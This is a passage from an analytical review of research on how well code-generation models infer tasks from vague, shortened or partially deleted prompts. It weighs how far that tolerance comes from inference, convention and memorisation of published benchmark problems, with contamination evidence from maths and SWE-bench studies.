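The vaguer prompts changed the function's name as well as the description. Akli and colleagues separated the two on HumanEval by testing another version that kept the original name. These are the pass@1 scores for five of the ten models:

| Model | Original prompt | Vaguer description, same name | Vaguer description, new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
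| GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6% | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9% | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2% | 41.5% | 45.1% |

Averaged over all ten models, the vaguer description lowered scores by 3.9 points and the new name lowered them by another 3.2. Akli and colleagues conclude that names matter most to small models, which is true of two of the three smallest. But Claude Sonnet 4 shows the same pattern. Although its score didn't fall when the description became vaguer, it failed 12 more of the 164 tasks when the name changed as well.

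That agrees with the deletion experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and the two other models did much worse when the name was masked. The effect is smaller here, as expected, because the rest of the description was still there and the new name was a vaguer synonym, such as "place_between" for "intersperse", rather than a meaningless word.

### From a bare signature to a full explanation

Zi and colleagues varied the amount of detail over a much wider range, using an evaluation method called PartialOrderEval. They gave GPT-4.1 the reference solution to each task and had it write a detailed, step-by-step description. They then shortened that description by summarising it, keeping a random selection of paragraphs, or cutting out a block of consecutive sentences. Including the bare signature and the full description, each task had 41 prompts.

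Besides HumanEval, they used two sets of 60 tasks from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. One set asks for ordinary serial code, and the other for parallel code written with OpenMP, a tool for dividing work among processor threads. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model from 2024, scored as follows:

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, serial | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
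| Full description | 86.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Full description with 80% of its paragraphs | 74.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The extra detail made no difference on HumanEval, but it raised the score by 18 points on the serial tasks and 30 on the parallel ones. So the original prompts for the specialised tasks left out a lot that the model could use. However, the full descriptions explain how to solve the task as well as what the program should do, so the gain isn't purely from clearer requirements. Zi and colleagues also rewrote or regenerated 25 of the ParEval descriptions until this model could solve the tasks reliably, which partly explains its near-perfect scores.

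The results for shortened descriptions are more useful for understanding deletion. Removing a fifth of the paragraphs lowered the HumanEval score by 11 points, while the 50-word summaries did better, at 80%. The comparison is imperfect because the paragraphs are also out of order in the example that Zi and colleagues print. But it supports the view that losing one necessary detail can do more harm than losing many words.

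The amount of detail the model needed also varied between tasks. A 100-word summary was enough on HumanEval, but on the OpenMP tasks the model reached only 80% with 200 words, 17 points below its score with the full description. Longer summaries more often specified the inputs, outputs, edge cases and steps of the solution. Zi and colleagues suggest that these details improved the scores, but did not test this by removing them one at a time.

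### Which missing details break the code

Random deletion removes many words that carry little information. When *Less is More* (2024) compressed task descriptions by 10%, the words it removed most often included "the" and "a", and pass@1 hardly changed. A targeted edit can do more damage while removing far fewer words.

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,749 prompts by 80 beginning programmers. Experts listed the facts each task's prompt needed, and prompts that lacked one of them almost always failed. Replacing the students' terms with more technical or less technical ones usually had little effect on Llama 3.1. One student described how to calculate a shopping bill with tax but did not mention rounding. In one test, the exact answer is 15.4401 but the expected answer is 15.44, so a program that follows the description fails. When the student added a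 sentence about rounding, the new program passed.

A missing requirement lowers a model's score only if the tests check for it. Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, looked for prompts on which a model failed ten times out of ten. They found 110 for GPT-4o mini among 375 tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with about 35 times as many tests. They then had the model use the test errors to write a prompt that worked. One original prompt asked for a decimal number in binary, as a string without leading zeros. The improved prompt added that negative numbers need a minus sign. Tests with only positive numbers would not have revealed that the original was incomplete.

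Sometimes no reader could guess the missing detail. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes attempts to regenerate whole code files from written descriptions. Typical failures came from descriptions that omitted an exact output string that the tests checked, or a rule, such as one against changing an object after it is created. A model could word an error message in many reasonable ways, but only one will match the test.

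*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) suggests that people also tend to leave out rules that matter unless something prompts them to consider those rules. In its experiment, 72 people with training in software requirements used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two programs, one of which suggests meeting times. When participants started without a written specification, their programs failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests. A simple template for the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints reduced this only to 19.7. A longer template that also asked for conditions that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties reduced it to 11.4.

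The researchers chose the hidden rules, partly from what seemed plausible for each task, so the size of the benefit depends on their choices. The groups differed clearly in a direct comparison, but in a model that adjusted for the task, the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also can't show which part of the longer template helped. Writing down conditions that must always hold has exactly the same statistical association with success as writing down forbidden behaviour, probably because the same participants did both.

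A model can fill some gaps by following convention. One of the MBPP edits in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* deleted "in ascending order" from a sorting task. Python sorts in ascending order by default, so the most obvious program is still correct. But following convention can also produce a program that fails the tests. Larbi and colleagues rewrote another MBPP task to request the volume of a prism without mentioning that it was triangular. The model wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input, which is a standard way to calculate the volume of a prism, but the tests supplied the measurements of a triangle.

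The kind of redundancy found in LiveCodeBench can't explain the 85% pass rate in the deletion experiment, because that experiment's prompts never included examples or constraints. The models had to fill in whatever was missing from the description and starter code, using programming convention or memory of the published problem.

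## How can a model work out the task from what is left?

Much of the deletion result makes sense if a model in effect compares the tasks that the remaining text could describe and writes code for the most likely one. It then needs only enough text to make the intended task more likely than the others, which can be much less than a full description. If this explanation is right, the model should go wrong when the user wants something other than the usual task.

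### Weighing the possible tasks

Call whatever is left of the prompt the remnant. The chance that the model writes a particular program is then

p(code | remnant) = Σ p(code | task) × p(task | remnant)

The sum runs over every task that the remnant could describe. The term p(task | remnant) is the weight the model in effect gives to a task, and p(code | task) is the chance that it would write this program if that were the task. By Bayes' rule, the weight depends on how well the task would explain the remnant and on how common the task is:

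p(task | remnant) ∝ p(remnant | task) × p(task)

The bare signature of LeetCode 434, countSegments, leaves "segment" undefined. With invented figures, the weights on its possible readings could be 70% for runs of non-space characters, 20% for pieces between commas and 10% for parts of a URL. A model that chose readings in those proportions and always coded them correctly would pass LeetCode's tests 70% of the time.

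In practice it would usually do better, because a temperature T below 1 makes the most likely option even more likely. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). At 0.7, the setting in the deletion experiment, the 70% would rise to about 81% if a single token decided the choice. At temperature 0 it would be 100%. So repeated samples can all behave the same way even when the model gives other readings some probability.

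If the model has to write code, choosing the most likely interpretation is also the best policy. Suppose the users who send this signature want the three programs in the same proportions. Always choosing the first program satisfies 70% of them, while choosing each program as often as users want it satisfies only 54% (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). But a benchmark task tests only one of these requests. If it is the most common one, the model scores 100% on the task, even though 30% of real users would get the wrong program.

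The formula also applies outside code. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, treat the answer to an ambiguous question as an average over its possible clarifications, such as the possible countries in "Who is the president of this country?" Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use nearly the same sum, with an extra term for the cue that evokes a task, and call the sum a conceptual abstraction.

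The formula describes how models behave, not a known internal process. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule to a written-down prior. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can produce such a weighted average if its internal states have certain properties. The theorem doesn't show that training leads large coding models to work this way. The formula also assumes that the remnant affects the code only through the choice of task, but a leftover phrase can influence how the model writes the program.

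### How much a function name narrows the choice

Picking one problem out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. For the 2,869 problems in Xia and colleagues' collection, that is

log₂ 2,869 ≈ 11.5 bits

This is only an illustration. Some problems are much better known than others, and nothing in the prompt restricts the task to this list.

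A descriptive function name can supply nearly all of the 11.5 bits. If only four problems in the collection could plausibly have a given name, it supplies 9.5 of them. Types usually supply less. If one problem in 16 took a string and returned a whole number, those types would supply 4 bits and leave about 180 candidates. A difference that large between the name and the types would explain why masking the name did so much harm in the deletion experiment.

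Even a descriptive function name can fit more than one problem. The problem about a value missing from an arithmetic progression uses the name missingNumber, and so does LeetCode 268, a better-known problem in which the list contains all but one of the numbers from 0 to n. A common solution to problem 268 subtracts the sum of the list from the sum of the numbers from 0 to n. Given [5, 7, 11, 13], the first example for the arithmetic progression problem, that program returns −26 instead of 9. The two signatures differ only in the parameter name ("arr" or "nums"), which would help only someone who remembered both problems.

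### Which words survive

Random deletion is more likely to spare the subject of a task than its details, because descriptions tend to repeat the subject and give each detail once. If every word has a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that a word used k times survives at least once is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

The table also shows the chances with 35% of the words left, which is what ten steps of Ismailov and Asanova's stated method would leave:

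| Times the word is used | Chance of survival, 10% left | Chance of survival, 35% left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 2 | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 41% | 88% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% |

A longer description might have four subject words, each used five times, and three requirements that each depend on a single word. With 10% of the text left, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 uses of a subject word survives, but only a one in a thousand chance that all three requirements do. After heavy deletion, the remaining text will usually show roughly what the task is about but will almost never contain the full requirements. The model can then pass the tests only if it would meet the missing requirements by default or has memorized them.

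### Filling in the rest from convention

The starter code rules out many programs. One HumanEval function is called has_close_elements and takes a list of numbers and a decimal called "threshold". Most programmers would correctly guess that it checks whether any two numbers are closer together than the threshold. Every prompt in the deletion experiment also asked for a Python program in a code block, so the model never had to work out what kind of answer to give.

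It also helps that problem-setters usually want one definite answer for each input and often promise that the input is valid. The constraints for the arithmetic progression problem guarantee a valid list of at least three numbers. If the tests respect this guarantee, a model that never sees it won't fail for omitting input checks. The same program could be a poor choice in a payroll system, where someone will eventually supply an empty list.

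In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They compiled 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt included half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather.

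None of these tasks involved writing code, but the pattern probably holds for code too, since edge cases in a program are also requirements that apply only under certain conditions. A model's defaults can also change without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o from the May 2024 version to the August 2024 one, the model became 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement for skimmable output. A coding model's tolerance of missing detail may also change between versions.

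A conventional default is less reliable in a project with its own rules. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Context to Intent*, had models complete functions from real code repositories, given the file name, the signature and the code above the function. They then added the docstring, the written description inside the function. The pass@1 scores were:

| Model | Without docstring | With docstring |
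|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder (16B) | 21.3% | 34.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.5% | 32.3% |

In one example, a model had to complete a function called serialize_data, which converts data into a form that a program can store or send. The project needed XML for compatibility with older systems, and the model wrote XML when it had the docstring. Without the docstring, the only hint was a "v1" version tag in the surrounding code, and the model chose JSON, the usual format today. A programmer new to the project might well have made the same mistake.

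Some of the missing information was in the surrounding code, though. Training DeepSeekCoder and CodeLlama to reason through that code before writing raised their pass@1 by more than 25% in relative terms. These experiments used benchmark repositories, so they don't measure how models do on private code, where conventions may be even less familiar. Missing descriptions are common in real code. In *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark built from whole repositories, 54.4% of the functions have no docstring and another 27.5% have only a one-line description.

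### Removing one kind of cue at a time

In an early study, *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) tested how much models relied on each part of the prompt. They divided HumanEval and MBPP prompts into three "blocks of influence": the function name with its inputs, the description, and the examples. They replaced the name with "func", deleted keywords from the description or removed the examples, and combined some of these changes. To preserve the task, they deleted a keyword only if a language model found a closely related word elsewhere in the prompt.

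They tested five families of models: CodeParrot, InCoder, CodeGen, Bloom and OpenAI's Codex. On average, scores fell by 19% of their original value without the name, 22% without the keywords and 15% without the examples. Removing both the name and the keywords cost about 40%. These are the results for the later version of Codex, the strongest model they tested:

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@1 |
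|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 91.4% | 60.1% |
| Name replaced | 44.5% | 90.4% | 57.9% |
| Keywords removed | 37.1% | 73.7% | 52.1% |
| Examples removed | 41.4% | 81.0% | 48.8% |
| Name replaced, keywords removed | 24.2% | 68.7% | 47.2% |
| Name replaced, examples removed | 34.1% | 72.5% | 42.6% |

Replacing the name lowered Codex's HumanEval score by 4.9 points and removing the keywords lowered it by 12.3, but doing both lowered it by 25.2, more than the sum of the two. One would expect this if either cue could partly make up for the loss of the other. For the 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, the combined loss of 14.6 points was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so the weaker model may not have been able to use the cues in this way.

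Without the name, Codex still solved 90.4% of the tasks at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100), almost as many as before. It could still write the right program but did so less often, which fits a shift in weight from the intended task to others. Mouselinos and his co-authors instead took the effect of names as a sign of memorisation. Their scores are consistent with both explanations, because a name could help a model infer the task or retrieve a stored solution.

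In one of their cases, the prompt's only example fits two readings of the task. The function string_xor takes two strings of zeros and ones and compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. With "binary" and other keywords deleted, Bloom wrote a program that treated each string as an ordinary decimal number. In the example, "010" and "110" should give "100". Bloom's program also returns "100" for that input by coincidence, so the example couldn't rule out the wrong reading. Given "11" and "11", however, the program returns "0" instead of "00".

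They also had Codex write functions from their names alone. In two cases, it chose a task that was sensible for the name but wrong. For sort_numbers, it sorted a list, but the actual task is to sort number words such as "three" and "one" within a string. For below_zero, it checked whether a number was negative, but the actual task is to find out whether a bank balance ever drops below zero.

Those models are now old, and some later ones cope better with small changes. Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, found that random variable names sharply reduced Codex's success on 40 beginners' problems, while InstructGPT and ChatGPT were less sensitive to superficial changes. Names still mattered when Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, put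 example code in the prompt and removed one feature at a time. Removing descriptive variable names lowered scores by up to 30 percentage points, much more than changing the code's formatting did. For the LeetCode tasks, the example was a correct solution to the problem itself, so models relied on names even when the prompt contained the complete logic.

### When the usual task wins

A model can choose a common task even when the prompt contains enough information to rule it out. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Short distances usually go with walking in the training data, and this association outweighs the purpose of the trip.

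On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model, with GPT at 8.8% and Claude at 16.2%. So models vary a lot in their tendency to give the usual answer.

Their mathematical explanation is less persuasive than the examples. They assume that, once the model has narrowed the choice to two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't affect their relative weights. The model then picks the more common one almost by definition. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when a model has seen the two cues together in training and learned which one matters. A coding model may have learned this for "sort" and "descending" but not for a rule that exists only in one company's software.

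### Remnants that mean nothing to people

Well before models could write useful programs, language systems gave the same answers when their inputs were cut to a few words. Feng and colleagues showed this with a method they called input reduction. At each step, they estimated how much each word contributed to the model's confidence and deleted one of the least important words, provided the prediction stayed the same. They tested the method on answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An average of between 1.5 and 2.3 words remained, and one question-answering model gave the same answer when only the word "did" was left.

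People found these remnants close to meaningless. When they had to choose between a remnant and an equally short random selection of words from the same sentence, they split almost evenly. Their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41% when they saw only the remnants. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos". This made the question unanswerable, because the paragraph described two teams, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

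The researchers blamed overconfidence, because nothing in the models' training had taught them to be less certain when the input no longer made sense. When the researchers trained the models to be uncertain about the remnants, the average remnant of a question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. In one example, "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". People's accuracy score rose from 32 on the original remnants to 52 on the longer ones, and the model did just as well on full questions as before.

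Unlike the deletion experiment, input reduction searches for a set of words that preserves the model's prediction, so it can't show how often random deletion would leave that prediction unchanged. The answers in the input-reduction tasks are also much easier to get right by chance. Choosing among three labels takes at most 1.6 bits, and the paragraph or picture stayed intact, whereas a program that passes a hundred tests is very unlikely to be a blind guess.

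If the remaining prompt identifies the task, one task has nearly all the weight and the formula reduces to p(code | task). The deleted words were redundant, so the model should be as confident as before. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. If a prompt fully reveals the task, a model can in principle do as well as if it had been given the task directly, but if different tasks lead to the same prompt, any model that must answer will make some errors.

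The wording of an answer seldom shows which of these situations the model was in. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to general questions that lacked necessary context, such as who or what the question was about. Of these answers, 52.0% were wrong, but only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. Expressions of doubt appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers and in 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

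## How much of the tolerance is memory of published problems?

Memory of published problems probably explains some of the tolerance, but no one has measured how much. Training data can include benchmark tasks or their solutions, which researchers call *contamination*. A model trained on such data might recognise a task from the few words left in the prompt and reproduce a known solution without working out the missing requirements.

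### Early signs in Codex

Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, gave OpenAI's Codex 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a programming practice site similar to LeetCode. They then removed or changed parts of the problem statements and ran the resulting programs through the site's own tests:

| Prompt | Problems tried | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full statement, first attempt | 115 | 111 |
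| No input and output specifications | 100 | 84 |
| First sentence only, with no goal stated | 88 | 33 |
| Goal changed | 20 | 3 |

One of the first-sentence prompts stated only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. A user might want to sort the students, find the best one or count the students in each class. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, as the HackerRank problem required. The program also read its input in HackerRank's format and passed every test. The name "Dr. John Wesley" makes the problem easy to identify, even though it has no bearing on what the program should do.

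Codex could have guessed the goal, since an average is an obvious calculation for a list of marks, but the exact input format is harder to guess. Karmakar and colleagues also found that the output for the 33 solved problems included matching starter code and comments, which is hard to explain without memory.

The 84% success rate without specifications is weaker evidence of memorization. Problems on the same site tend to share conventions, such as giving the number of items on the first line, and a model that knew these conventions could guess the format of a problem it had never seen. The experiment included no unpublished problems in the same style, so it can't show how often that happens.

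One changed problem asked for the elements of a set to be multiplied instead of added, and Codex still added them. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that memory was strong enough to stop the model from generalising. They report that the failed programs often solved the original problem, but they don't say how many of the 17 did. A model can also fail a changed task for reasons other than memory. OpenAI had kept HumanEval out of Codex's training data, yet when Karmakar and colleagues varied a HumanEval task about the logical operation XOR, Codex failed on the less common NAND and XNOR.

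Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, had already found signs of both memory and flexibility in GitHub Copilot, which ran on a version of Codex. When they typed only "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description and wrote a function that returned the smallest number of coins needed. It used American coin values (25, 10, 5 and 1 cents), which the prompt didn't mention. The benchmark task with that opening asks for the number of each type of coin, so Copilot had completed the prompt as a similar, common exercise.

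They also changed several steps in the description of a checksum task, including the divisor and the letters whose values the program had to add. Copilot implemented every change correctly. This is only one example, but it shows that a model that relies on familiar tasks when the prompt is short can still follow unfamiliar instructions when the prompt includes all of them.

### Can the model finish the question?

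A model can produce a correct program from memory or by inference. The missing words of a question are much harder to infer, so researchers use them to test for memory. In a *partial-prompt test*, they show a model the first part of a benchmark question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They may also check whether it gives the right answer to the unfinished question.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths questions. One question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question, about the divisors of n.

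They compared MATH-500 with a set called LiveMathBench, using a version from May 2025, after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. The percentages of questions that the models completed exactly were:

| Share of question shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

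With 60% of each question shown, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 but only 2.0% of LiveMathBench, whose questions are newer. Results from MATH-500 alone would therefore overstate how well the model copes with losing 40% of a question. General weakness at new maths probably doesn't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 models do well on recent sets when they get the full questions.

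However, a model may not have memorised a question even if it is public. When given the first 60% of each of the 272 questions in MinervaMath, an older public set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one exactly.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in other Qwen models. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58–60% of MATH-500 but at most 3.3% of AIME 2025, a recent maths contest. On a set of factual questions, the Qwen models were not consistently better than a Llama model at restoring missing text, which counts against the idea that they are simply good at finishing questions.

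Random deletion leaves scattered words instead of an intact beginning. *LogitTrace* (2025) reports a case closer to random deletion: a model given only a few keywords from a question produced the correct answer with full reasoning. The paper attributes this to direct recall, but the keywords may have been enough for the model to reconstruct the question, and a single case can't rule that out.

### False alarms and missed recall

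Partial-prompt tests can be wrong in both directions. A model may complete an unseen question because its ending is predictable, or fail to complete one it has seen.

In November 2026, Anand's *How Much Is Left Matters* measured the false alarms by testing seven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, R1-Distill and Olmo 3 families on 60 questions from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. All seven models came out before the 2026 contest, so any exact completion of its questions must be a false alarm.

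Given 40% or 60% of a question, the models never completed it exactly. Given 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases overall and 6.2% on the 2026 questions. Contest questions often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and that may be all that is left to complete. A looser criterion, which accepts a continuation that closely resembles the missing text, gave false alarms in 2.1% of cases with 60% of the question shown and 13.1% with 80%.

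These results support Wu and colleagues' main finding, which relied on exact matches with 60% of the question shown. They also suggest that another result from the same study may not reflect memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions when it saw 80% of the text but none when it saw 60%, as one would expect if short endings were easy to guess.

Missing text of eight words or fewer accounted for about half to three-quarters of the looser criterion's flags on MATH-500. Anand therefore calibrated the test by comparing each model with models from other families on the same question. A flag counted as specific to a model only if the other families' continuations were mostly unlike the missing text. This separates knowledge of a particular question from an ending that any good model could predict. With 60% of the question shown, the results on MATH-500 were:

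| Model | Questions flagged | Still flagged after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 1.6% |

Calibration removed most of the flags for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept about half. The signal from the two Qwen2.5 models also remained when 40% or 80% of the question was shown, so it probably reflects real recall.

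However, calibration also hides any recall the families share. If every family had memorised a question, all of them would complete it and the test would flag none. This would be a serious problem for LeetCode, whose problems and solutions are widely available, so most coding models have probably seen many of them.

The study couldn't calculate a rate for missed recall, because that requires knowing exactly which questions each model saw in training, but it did find a likely example. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 exactly, although it is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6%. The distilled model may have lost the exact wording but kept some of the benefit of having seen the questions. Anand considers this consistent with a miss but not proof of one, and recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence.

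All of these tests used maths questions. No one appears to have run them on the 50 LeetCode problems from the deletion experiment.

### The parameter that the task did not mention

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found many faulty tests, also looked for contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for.

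GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an "edit_only parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model knew about it from the release notes. The model then reasoned that the code it was given might be older than the parameter and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

This is the clearest case of memory filling a gap in a prompt. The prompt left out a specific name that the tests required and that general programming convention doesn't determine. A programmer might have chosen the same name independently, but GPT-5.2 referred to the name as something that already existed in a Django release, though nothing in the task suggested that. In the deletion experiment, by contrast, code that splits a string at spaces could come from memory of LeetCode 434 or from a sensible guess, and the program would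 look the same either way.

In this example, the release notes gave GPT-5.2 information about a later version of the code it had to change. That doesn't show that the model had memorised the benchmark's solution, because release notes are ordinary documentation that a developer working with Django would want a model to know. But if a company asked for a new feature in its private software, no published release notes would describe it, so the model would have to ask for the name or make one up. OpenAI describes only this one of the 31 tasks, so it's unclear how many of the others involved memory.

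To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models on every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, solution and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details that the other model hadn't been given. One judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

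All three models reproduced parts of some tasks:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task ID. It gave details of the description and the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames, including the line numbers.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a task ID and a short account of the issue. It named the right file and function, and quoted a comment and the code that the fix had removed. Since that code had been part of the public project, this may be memory of the project and not of the fix.
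- **GPT-5.2** received a task ID and part of the description, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition that the fix added, which also checks for a missing password.

OpenAI describes the last answer as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the correct line in the wrong place. The real fix first looks for the username under another name and then checks whether it is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it would reject a login that supplied the username under the other name.

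OpenAI selected these examples and gives no overall rate. The prompts also asked the models to remember, so the examples show what the models could recall, not how often they use it when solving a task. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks for each model they tested, and recall of the fix or its tests in more than 18%.

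The lower figure is more informative, because the higher one includes tasks for which a model only named the right file or function, which models can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark.

### Remembering what the code does

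A model can also reproduce a program's logic without reproducing its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues call this *functional memorization* in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (June 2026). They tested four open-weight models on functions from the models' training data. Each model received a function's signature and some of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do. This makes the task similar to a coding prompt stripped down to its signature.

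They compared each model with an earlier or less-trained version that had not been through the training stage containing those functions. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

1. The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. Its text was not close to the original's.
3. The comparison model's version did not reach the 80% threshold.

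The third condition is there to exclude functions that a model could work out from general knowledge.

In one example, the original function contained arbitrary fixed values for particular cities, which nobody could work out from the signature. OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with a completely different structure that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs. The comparison model's function matched on none of them.

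Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and programming language. Those rates are low, but the sample consisted of functions with logic worth protecting, such as business rules, rather than well-known exercises. The functions that a model reproduced in this way also tended to have many near-duplicates in the training data, with similar meaning but different text. In Python, they averaged 83 such near-duplicates, compared with 14 for functions that the model did not reproduce.

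Popular LeetCode problems probably fit that description very well, since thousands of people write and post their own solutions. The rate of functional memorization could therefore be much higher for them, although Meeus and colleagues did not test this. They also acknowledge that the fully trained models had seen other new data besides the functions in question, so some of the apparent memory may be better general ability.

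Functional memorisation makes contamination harder to rule out. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing text would have missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour tests flagged. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, relied on a text comparison to check its tasks for contamination. The passing solutions looked little like the original code, which the paper takes as a sign that the models wrote them independently. It adds that this doesn't prove the absence of memorisation. Remembered logic in new wording would also look little like the original code.

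### What memory predicts for new problems

Besides the text and the logic of particular solutions, a model has general knowledge of problem types. For example, it may know that counting words usually means splitting a string at spaces, without remembering any one problem about it. This is the kind of knowledge that a good programmer also uses to fill gaps. The three kinds of memory would all help with a stripped version of a published problem, but they predict different results on new ones:

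| What the model remembers | New problem of a familiar type, with details missing | New problem whose missing detail is an unusual rule |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a published problem or solution | No help | No help |
| The logic of a published solution | Helps only if the same logic solves the new problem | No help, and may lead to the old solution |
| General knowledge of the problem type | Helps if the usual requirements apply | Leads to the usual solution, which is wrong |

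Suppose a new problem is to find the length of the longest segment in a string, but the prompt omits the definition of a segment. A model that relied on memory of the solution to LeetCode 434 would return the number of segments, which is wrong. It could instead use general knowledge to split the string at spaces and measure the longest piece, which is probably right. If the omitted definition required a segment to contain a digit, neither memory nor general knowledge would be enough.

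Models' tolerance of missing detail should largely disappear on new problems if they mostly rely on the text or logic of published solutions. If they mostly rely on general knowledge instead, they should still tolerate missing detail in new problems, except those with unusual requirements.

Most comparisons of old and new coding problems use complete prompts, so they test only indirectly whether models tolerate missing detail because they remember published problems. Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, gave GPT-4o 1,191 LeetCode problems. Among medium and hard problems, it solved fewer of the recent ones. They attribute this to memorisation, but newer problems may also be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label.

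Jo and colleagues then took 750 problems that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one keyword in each with a synonym. GPT-4o still solved 93% of them, and about 91% when three keywords were replaced. They see the loss as further evidence of memorisation. However, they selected problems that the model had solved in one attempt and don't report running the unchanged prompts again, so some of the loss could be ordinary variation between attempts. GPT-4o also rarely needed the exact wording, which is evidence against simple verbatim recall but fits both memory of the logic and general knowledge.

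### What the deletion experiment leaves open

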